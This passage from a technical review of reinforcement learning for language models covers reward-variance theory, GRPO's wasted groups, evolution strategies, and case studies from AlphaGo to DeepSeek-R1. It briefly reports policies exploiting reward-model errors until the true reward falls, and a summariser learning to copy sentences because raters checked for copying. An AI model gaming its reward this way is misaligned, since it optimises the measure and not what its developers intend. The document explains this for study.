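L is the length of the reply in tokens, and C measures how much the network's outputs can change when its parameters change. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's replies to that prompt. If the replies all earn nearly the same reward, the gradient is nearly zero, whether that reward is high or low.

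Subtracting the mean reward as a baseline leaves the gradient unchanged, so the gradient is the average of (reward − mean) times the score function. The score function of an L-token reply has norm at most √2 · L · C, and the average distance of the reward from its mean is at most STD. The norm of the gradient is therefore at most √2 · L · C · STD. This bound is tighter than the published one for rewards in this range, but the practical consequence is the same.

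In the two-answer policy, the gradient equals √(p(1 − p)) times the standard deviation of the ratings. With the usual ratings of 7 and 3 and a probability of only 0.0001 for A, the standard deviation is 0.04 and the gradient is 0.0004, even though the average rating is barely above 3 out of a possible 7. Supervised training with A as the right answer would follow the derivative of log p(A), which is almost exactly 1. The expected reward can therefore be almost flat where the model is most wrong, which is where the cross-entropy loss is steepest.

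The 2023 paper extends the result to PPO, whose gradient has the same bound at the start of each round of updates. Adam, the usual optimiser, does not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts whose responses have nearly equal ratings still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

Razin and colleagues measured how common such prompts are in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base, they generated ten replies to each of 5,000 training prompts per dataset. Three of the seven datasets had many prompts on which the rewards were low and almost identical. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on those prompts, and its results relative to supervised training were worst on the datasets with the most of them. Learning was still very slow in controlled experiments that removed the problem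 of finding good outputs.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of reply pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy ignores the distance between the two scores. A reward model that gives the better reply, A, 5.01 and the other, B, 5.00 ranks them correctly, but at p(A) = 0.2 the gradient is 0.0016, compared with 0.64 for scores of 7 and 3.

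Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this observation into statements about training time. Their key quantity is reward variance, the spread of scores among the policy's own replies. (It is separate from the variance of gradient estimates, which earlier sections discussed.) They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

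(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum training time tenfold. A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, so the proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small.

A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The accurate model ranks all the likely replies correctly but gives them nearly the same score. The inaccurate one scores a single very good reply far above everything else and ranks almost all the other pairs wrongly. This second theorem covers only a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible reply. Both theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps.

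Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as a simulated ground truth and relabelled a preference dataset with it. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of this data and made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale and trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, which estimates the policy gradient from samples, repeating each run three times.

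The squeezed model had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five fitted models. Training with it raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, improvement in the ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies, and 0.94 with an average of reward variance and accuracy. The comparison covers only a few reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly, so the negative correlation doesn't establish a general rule.

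For the first couple of passes, one of the fitted reward models worked better than ArmoRM, whose reward variance was 0.256. With longer training, gains from the fitted models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited the models' mistakes. High variance speeds up learning towards whatever scores highly, even if the scores are inaccurate. In a further experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in the true reward.

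Part of this problem is the scale of the scores. If every score were 100 times smaller, a step size 100 times larger would compensate. GRPO makes a similar correction for each prompt by dividing by the standard deviation, but this doesn't help when every reply in the group gets the same score, because there are no differences to magnify.

### When every answer gets the same mark

If all the answers in a group fail, or all succeed, every advantage in GRPO and RLOO is zero, so the reward produces no update for that prompt. Only a penalty for drifting from the starting model, if the trainer uses one, can still change the parameters.

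With rewards of 1 and 0, the chance of such a wasted group depends on the success rate q and the number of answers k:

P(all the same) = q^k + (1 − q)^k

| Success rate | 4 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.003% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 93.8% |

Success rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9% give the same figures as 10%, 1% and 0.1%, because a group of answers that all succeed is as uninformative as a group that all fail. At a 1% success rate with 16 answers per prompt, 85% of the generated text belongs to groups that provide no training signal.

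Despite the zeros, RLOO's estimate is correct on average over all groups, so the occasional mixed group has a correspondingly larger effect. But the zeros waste computation and make the estimate depend on rare events. If the model never succeeds, sampling more groups will not help.

Larger groups and partial credit both make mixed marks more likely. Razin and colleagues (2023) tested other remedies for rewards with too little spread. A higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output did not solve the problem. A short phase of supervised training worked best. On some datasets, after supervised training on right answers to just 1% of the prompts, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. A trainer may therefore need a few worked examples before ratings alone become useful.

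### Random changes to the parameters

Evolution strategies add noise to a model's parameters instead of its outputs, which is another way to get different results from a model that keeps failing. Researchers had assumed the method would need far too many trials for a model with billions of parameters.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies evolution strategies to language models with only 30 trials per update. Each trial adds random noise to the model's parameters and scores the altered model on the training questions. The altered model always picks its most probable token, so all the randomness comes from the parameters. The update moves the original parameters towards the alterations that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. The program stores only the random seeds and regenerates the noise from them, and it never runs a backward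 pass.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models tested. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved 0.1% of the puzzles before training, at most 0.5% after GRPO, and 14.4% after evolution strategies. If the model's sampled answers also succeeded 0.1% of the time, about 97% of GRPO's groups of 30 would have contained no correct answer. Evolution strategies may have avoided this problem because altering the parameters can change which answers the model is likely to give.

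Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, using the original code for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. The table shows Countdown accuracy in per cent. For GRPO in the original study, it shows the better of the two results.

| Model | Evolution strategies, original | GRPO, original | Evolution strategies, re-test | GRPO, re-test |
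|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies scored about the same in both studies, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in the re-test as in the first study. The original advantage of evolution strategies therefore seems due in large part to how the first study ran GRPO. Across four tasks and two models, GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons in the re-test, usually by no more than three or four points.

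Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found the opposite order in a third study, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, which trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 updates, evolution strategies led GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 points on every task. After 100 updates, evolution strategies were slightly ahead on three tasks and 6.8 points behind on chemistry. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), which also studies evolution strategies on language models, describes the earlier results of Qiu and colleagues as competitive with reinforcement learning, a fair summary of all three comparisons.

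It is still surprising that 30 trials can train billions of parameters. Hoy and colleagues explain it by separating the few directions in parameter space that affect the task from the many that barely do. In the second group, the updates amount to a random walk, whose expected squared length after T updates is

α² · d · T / N

where α is the step size, d the number of parameters and N the number of trials per update. With their settings and 4 billion parameters, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. Nearly all of the movement was therefore noise. GRPO moved the parameters by only 1.0 and 1.8 over the same sequence of tasks, with similar accuracy.

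An estimate can thus be extremely noisy and still train a model, provided most of the noise falls where it does not affect the reward. That noise may still affect the model's other abilities. After training on all four tasks in turn, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found a steadier loss with evolution strategies. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion, kept falling after Countdown performance had levelled off and ended about 10% below its best value, while accuracy with GRPO stayed stable. This resembles the image experiments in which noisy updates degraded pictures in ways unrelated to the reward.

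Evolution strategies seem to give more consistent results than GRPO. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, the standard deviation of the final reward across four runs was 0.004 to 0.008 with evolution strategies and 0.038 to 0.062 with GRPO. They suggest that drawing noise once per model, instead of once per token, makes the estimate more reliable over long answers, but say that direct evidence for this is still missing.

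### Is there a reward gradient hidden in GRPO?

Evolution strategies use no backward pass. The value-gradient hypothesis of Asadulaev and colleagues is that GRPO's backward pass contains more information than it seems to, because it approximately carries the signal λ_t of the pathwise method. This signal measures how a small change in the model's state would change later reward. If the hypothesis is correct, it would help explain why GRPO works on long answers without a critic.

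The exact part of the argument applies to a continuous version of text generation, in which each action is a smooth function of the state plus independent noise, and the next state and the reward are differentiable. Under these assumptions, the backward pass through the whole sequence gives, on average, the gradient of expected future reward. None of these assumptions hold at the sampling step of a real language model, because it chooses among discrete tokens.

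The link from this result to GRPO is also weak. The paper's formula multiplies the advantage by the reward for the current token and then differentiates the product, but GRPO's update doesn't include that reward factor. When the only reward comes at the end of the answer, the factor is zero for every token except the last, yet GRPO updates the probabilities of all the tokens.

Asadulaev and colleagues give an approximation theorem for real tokens. Its proof reuses the continuous result to match the immediate credit for each token, so the theorem also depends on the relaxation. The remaining error depends on the policy's uncertainty and on a constant that contains 1/τ, where τ is the temperature of the smoothed sampling step. This constant grows without limit as τ approaches zero and the smoothed step approaches real sampling.

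The backward pass differentiates the advantage-weighted log-probabilities of tokens the model has already sampled, even where it passes through attention to earlier positions. This is the ordinary score-function update, whether or not it resembles a reward gradient.

Asadulaev and colleagues tested a prediction about when reinforcement learning should help most. They took 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, and trained each with GRPO for 10 to 30 updates. The task was to copy one of four labels from the prompt, and the reward was the probability the model gave the correct label. For each checkpoint, they calculated a score by multiplying the estimated strength of the value-gradient signal by the room for improvement. The rank correlation between this score and the gain from training was about 0.60. When they added the checkpoint's initial reward to the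 score, the result had a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward.

These correlations show that the score has some predictive value on this task, but they do not isolate the gradient signal, because almost any theory would predict larger gains for a model with more room for improvement. The answer is also a single label, so the task cannot show whether credit is assigned correctly across a long sequence of sampled words.

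A more direct approach is to make the tokens differentiable during training. Asadulaev and colleagues cite Soft-GRPO, a 2025 method that uses Gumbel noise to generate softened tokens. They say it replaces reinforcement learning with backpropagation through the sequence and gets better results, which they take as support for their hypothesis. They give no figures for the improvement and did not run the method themselves.

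## What systems trained on wins, human ratings and test results show

The controlled experiments compared one estimator with another. The large systems below show whether the score-function estimator works at scale when the reward has no derivative. None of them has a matching version trained with the pathwise estimator, so they can't show how the two estimators compare.

### Wins and losses at Go

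AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how they trained its policy network. They began with supervised learning on 28.4 million positions from games between strong human players, which took about three weeks on 50 GPUs. They then copied the network and trained the copy further with REINFORCE.

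The copy played whole games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A win earned 1, a loss earned −1, and nothing else earned a reward. For each game, the update added up

∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · (z − v(s_t))

over the moves, where z is the result and v(s_t) is a baseline. In the first round of training the baseline was zero, so every move in a won game became more likely, including the mistakes. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, so most of this credit was noise. In a second round, a learned value function served as the baseline and improved performance slightly.

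Training used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, and took one day on 50 GPUs. That is about 1,200 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 25,000 for the supervised stage. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised one. It had the same design and started from the supervised network's parameters, so the improvement came from learning on wins and losses. The gain is roughly one amateur dan, which is one grade on the scale that ranks serious amateurs.

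The new network also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations before each move, while the network sampled a move from its probabilities. An earlier network trained only on human moves won 11% of its games against Pachi, but the gap also reflects differences in network design.

AlphaGo searches ahead from moves that a policy network suggests, and it played better with suggestions from the supervised network than with those from the stronger reinforcement-learning network. Silver and colleagues think this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Image generators lost variety under reward training for a similar reason. The reinforcement-learning network contributed indirectly by playing out the later part of more than 30 million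 games. The results trained the value network that AlphaGo uses to judge positions.

### Star ratings from eBay customers

AlphaGo's training produced about 15 indisputable game results per second. People rate things much more slowly and often disagree with each other.

Customers on eBay's Spanish site could rate the machine translation of an English product title from one to five stars. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles, to try to improve a translation network. The network started with a BLEU score of 28.4 and scored 28.2 after learning directly from the stars. It also scored 28.2 after learning from stars that the researchers had assigned at random.

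The ratings had little to do with translation quality. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with the customers' ratings. The experts barely agreed with each other, perhaps because many titles are strings of keywords. Customers may also have been rating the product, its picture or their purchase.

The ratings also came from a system that always showed its single best translation, so neither the ordinary score-function estimator nor the likelihood-ratio correction for old samples applied. The researchers used methods designed for this kind of data, and these methods worked in simulations with clean scores, so unreliable ratings were probably the main problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites the eBay case as evidence that noise in human feedback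 can prevent learning completely.

Customers' clicks worked better than their star ratings for training a translation system. Kreutzer and colleagues collected about 164,000 clicks from customers who searched in Spanish and chose from translated titles. They rewarded each word of a translation that matched a word in the customer's search. This reward has no derivative, since a word either matches or doesn't, but it scores each word separately. Combined with supervised training, it raised the average match between titles and searches from 46% to 68%.

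Most of that gain came from supervised training on the old system's translations, without using the customers' searches. This training alone raised the match to 63% and BLEU to 34.4, and the reward added only another 0.1 to BLEU. The network mainly benefited from seeing product titles, which its original training data did not include.

### Eight hundred careful ratings

The eBay result did not show whether better ratings would help. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked university students who knew German and English well to rate 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. Some students were stricter than others, so the researchers put each student's ratings on a common scale before averaging them. They compared several ways of training on the averaged ratings.

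| Reward | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (the starting network) | 27.0 |
| The students' ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| A reward model fitted to the students' ratings | 28.1 |
| A reward model fitted to simulated ratings of the same translations | 28.2 |
| Unlimited simulated ratings | 32.5 |

The simulated ratings measured how closely a translation matched a reference, so they had none of the students' inconsistency. Replacing the students' ratings with simulated ones gained only 0.1 points, while an unlimited supply of simulated ratings gained more than 4. In this experiment, the shortage of ratings was therefore a much bigger problem than their inconsistency.

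The network sampled five translations of each sentence during training. The TED training set has about 153,000 sentences, so one pass would produce about 765,000 translations, nearly 1,000 times as many as the students had rated. A reward model predicts ratings for the rest.

The comparison somewhat favors the reward model, which also trained on 90,000 translations from other subjects that a program had scored against references. The strong BLEU results from the unlimited simulated ratings are also unsurprising, since the ratings and BLEU both measure similarity to a reference. But the reward model was useful without being very accurate. The rank correlation between its predictions and a standard measure of translation errors was only about −0.22.

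### Two million samples from five thousand comparisons

A year later, researchers at OpenAI used the same approach on a larger language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained it to continue passages of fiction in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. For each style, people made 5,000 comparisons, each time choosing the best of four continuations. The researchers then used PPO to train the policy on 2 million continuations.

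People had read at most 20,000 continuations, counting all four options in every comparison, which is 1% of the 2 million that PPO used. At ten seconds per continuation, a person would need about 5,600 hours to rate all 2 million, or nearly three years of full-time work. Training would also have to pause for ratings before each update, whereas a reward model rates a whole batch almost immediately.

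The reward model also turned comparisons into numbers. Ziegler and colleagues had found that people struggled to give consistent ratings on a fine scale, and that comparisons were almost as useful in tests on artificial tasks. But the score-function estimator has to multiply by a number. The reward model therefore gives each continuation a score r, and treats the probability that a person prefers continuation b as

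P(b is best) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r₀) + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃))

Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 correspond to probabilities of about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Training the reward model raises the probability of the options people chose. Adding the same amount to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward. This is harmless because adding a constant to every reward also leaves the average policy gradient unchanged.

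PPO used only the value of this score, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and never the reward model's derivative.

To measure how many judgements the reward model saved, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human raters with a program that scored how positive a passage was. In one set of runs, PPO used the program's score for every sample. In another, it used a reward model trained on a limited number of the program's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the second approach did nearly as well as the first, which used 2 million scores.

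On the style tasks, human raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. They also preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on the automatic positivity score 77% of the time. Quadrupling the number of comparisons to 20,000 made almost no difference.

This happened even though people often disagreed about which text was best. When choosing among four positive continuations, the researchers agreed with the hired raters 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The choices were noisy but contained some information about the text, and the reward model could average over thousands of them. The eBay stars contained too little information about translation quality for averaging to help.

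Summarization was harder. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences from the article but skipped irrelevant openings. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters judged accuracy quickly by checking whether the text was copied. If so, the policy learned what those raters rewarded, which differed somewhat from what the researchers wanted.

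A reward model can also become unreliable as the policy changes, because it was trained on texts from an earlier policy. On one of the two summary datasets, raters preferred, 71% of the time, a policy whose reward model had received new comparisons throughout training. On the style tasks, updating the reward model made no noticeable difference.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method from a few narrow tasks to the wide range of requests that users sent to OpenAI's models. People compared several models' answers to these requests, and OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune GPT-3 on their preferences. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3, but raters found their answers more appropriate and better at following explicit constraints. The training data also included human demonstrations of good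 answers, so comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Right answers and working code

In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can replace both human raters and a reward model. The reward from these checks has no useful slope, because changing one digit of a correct answer makes it wrong, and deleting one bracket can stop a program from running.

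DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used rewards of this kind to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, as described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The reward combined accuracy with a check that the model had laid out its reasoning in the required format. According to the survey, the result demonstrates that a language model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning, without reasoning examples written or labelled by people.

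R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. Neither problem is surprising, because a correct answer in the right format earned the full reward even if the explanation was confusing.

DeepSeek first trained the full R1 model on several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for using one language consistently. After that, it ran another round of supervised training on about 800,000 samples, which combined the best of the model's own answers with material on other subjects. A final round of reinforcement learning added reward models of human preferences, since no program can check whether a reply is helpful.

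R1's training combined rewards from programs with rewards from predicted human judgement, and GRPO could use both because it needs only their values. R1-Zero provides clearer evidence about the policy-gradient estimator because its reasoning training had no supervised stage. It still relied on pretraining, which had made some correct answers likely enough for the policy to sample.

### At most one bit per attempt

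Marking an answer right or wrong takes little computation, but generating the answer can take a great deal. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, reports that R1's reasoning could run to 32,000 tokens. The first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a version released in May 2025 used about 23,000.

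Suppose a trainer samples a group of 16 answers to each problem, and each answer is 12,000 tokens long, for a total of 192,000 tokens per group. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups are wasted, so the trainer has to generate about 1.3 million tokens on average to get one useful group.

Ord uses information theory to make this point more generally. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The gradient computed from the mark may have billions of entries, but the trainer could compute the score function before seeing the mark. The mark only determines how far to move along the score function, and in which direction.

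If the model passes with probability q, the average information in one mark is

H(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

On average, a pass-or-fail test result carries one bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The figures for 90% and 99% are the same as for 10% and 1%, so a test that the system nearly always passes or nearly always fails provides very little information for training.

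In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits if all are equally likely. Most tokens are partly predictable from the text before them, and Ord estimates that each token gives about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. That comes to 30,000 bits over 10,000 tokens, while a reasoning attempt of the same length gives one bit.

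Longer tasks widen the gap. Ord estimates that an AI agent working on a task that takes a person an hour and a half might write a million tokens before it passes or fails, though he calls this figure a guess. He also cites METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, which found that the length of tasks that models can complete had been doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If training attempts lengthen at anything like that rate, the information per token will fall quickly.

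The limit comes from the reward, not from the score-function estimator. Evolution strategies, or retraining on the successful answers, would also get only one bit from each pass-or-fail mark. A differentiable reward can provide much more information. For example, the slope of an image's rating has a separate number for every pixel, which helps explain why pathwise methods learned from so few images. But a pass-or-fail test has no slope for a pathwise method to use.

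### How much a few bits can do

Each attempt provides at most one bit of information, but Ord warns against reading too much into this limit. A model may not absorb all the information in its pretraining text, and much of that text is of little use. For example, few people would want a model to learn the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, even though it contains many bits. Whether an attempt succeeded, by contrast, nearly always matters for the task.

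The older systems show that a small amount of relevant information can change a model's behaviour substantially. AlphaGo's 1.28 million game results contained at most 1.28 million bits, but training on them produced a network that usually beat one trained on 28.4 million expert positions. In the style experiments, each choice among four continuations carried at most 2 bits, so 5,000 choices carried at most 10,000 bits, or about 1.25 kilobytes. Training on those choices changed a model with 774 million parameters enough that raters preferred its writing more than 85% of the time.

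Both networks had already learned a great deal from human moves or human text. GPT-2 could already write cheerful fiction, so the comparisons only had to make it do so more often, whereas ten thousand bits would have been too few to teach it English. The information limit therefore matters less when the reward selects among a model's existing abilities than when the model has to learn those abilities from the reward.

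Trainers can also give partial credit instead of a pass or a fail. A scale of 16 equally likely marks would carry 4 bits instead of 1. A 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. The eBay clicks provided a different kind of detail, in the form of credit for individual words.

Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds by teaching narrow skills in depth. He points out that DeepMind's agents became superhuman at particular games, but that learning one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. He therefore expects reasoning models to improve most on the subjects their developers train them on, and to gain fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining produced. The results for Go and for writing style are consistent with this, since each run trained one narrow skill. But he presents it as a hypothesis, and testing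 it would require comparing models on many subjects left out of their reward training.

A low information rate does not by itself mean that returns will diminish quickly. If every attempt needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit throughout training, doubling the compute would still double the number of marks. The information rate falls during training only if the attempts lengthen or the pass rate moves close to 0% or 100%. Developers can keep the pass rate away from these extremes by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time, but as the model improves, those problems have to be harder, and harder problems tend to need longer attempts.

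In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more computation for answering questions typically takes 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in training therefore gives about half the improvement of a tenfold increase in computation for answering. He bases this on benchmark results that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. Developers could make such large increases in training at first because they had started from very little reinforcement learning, but he expects further increases on that scale to become impractical soon.

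Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.
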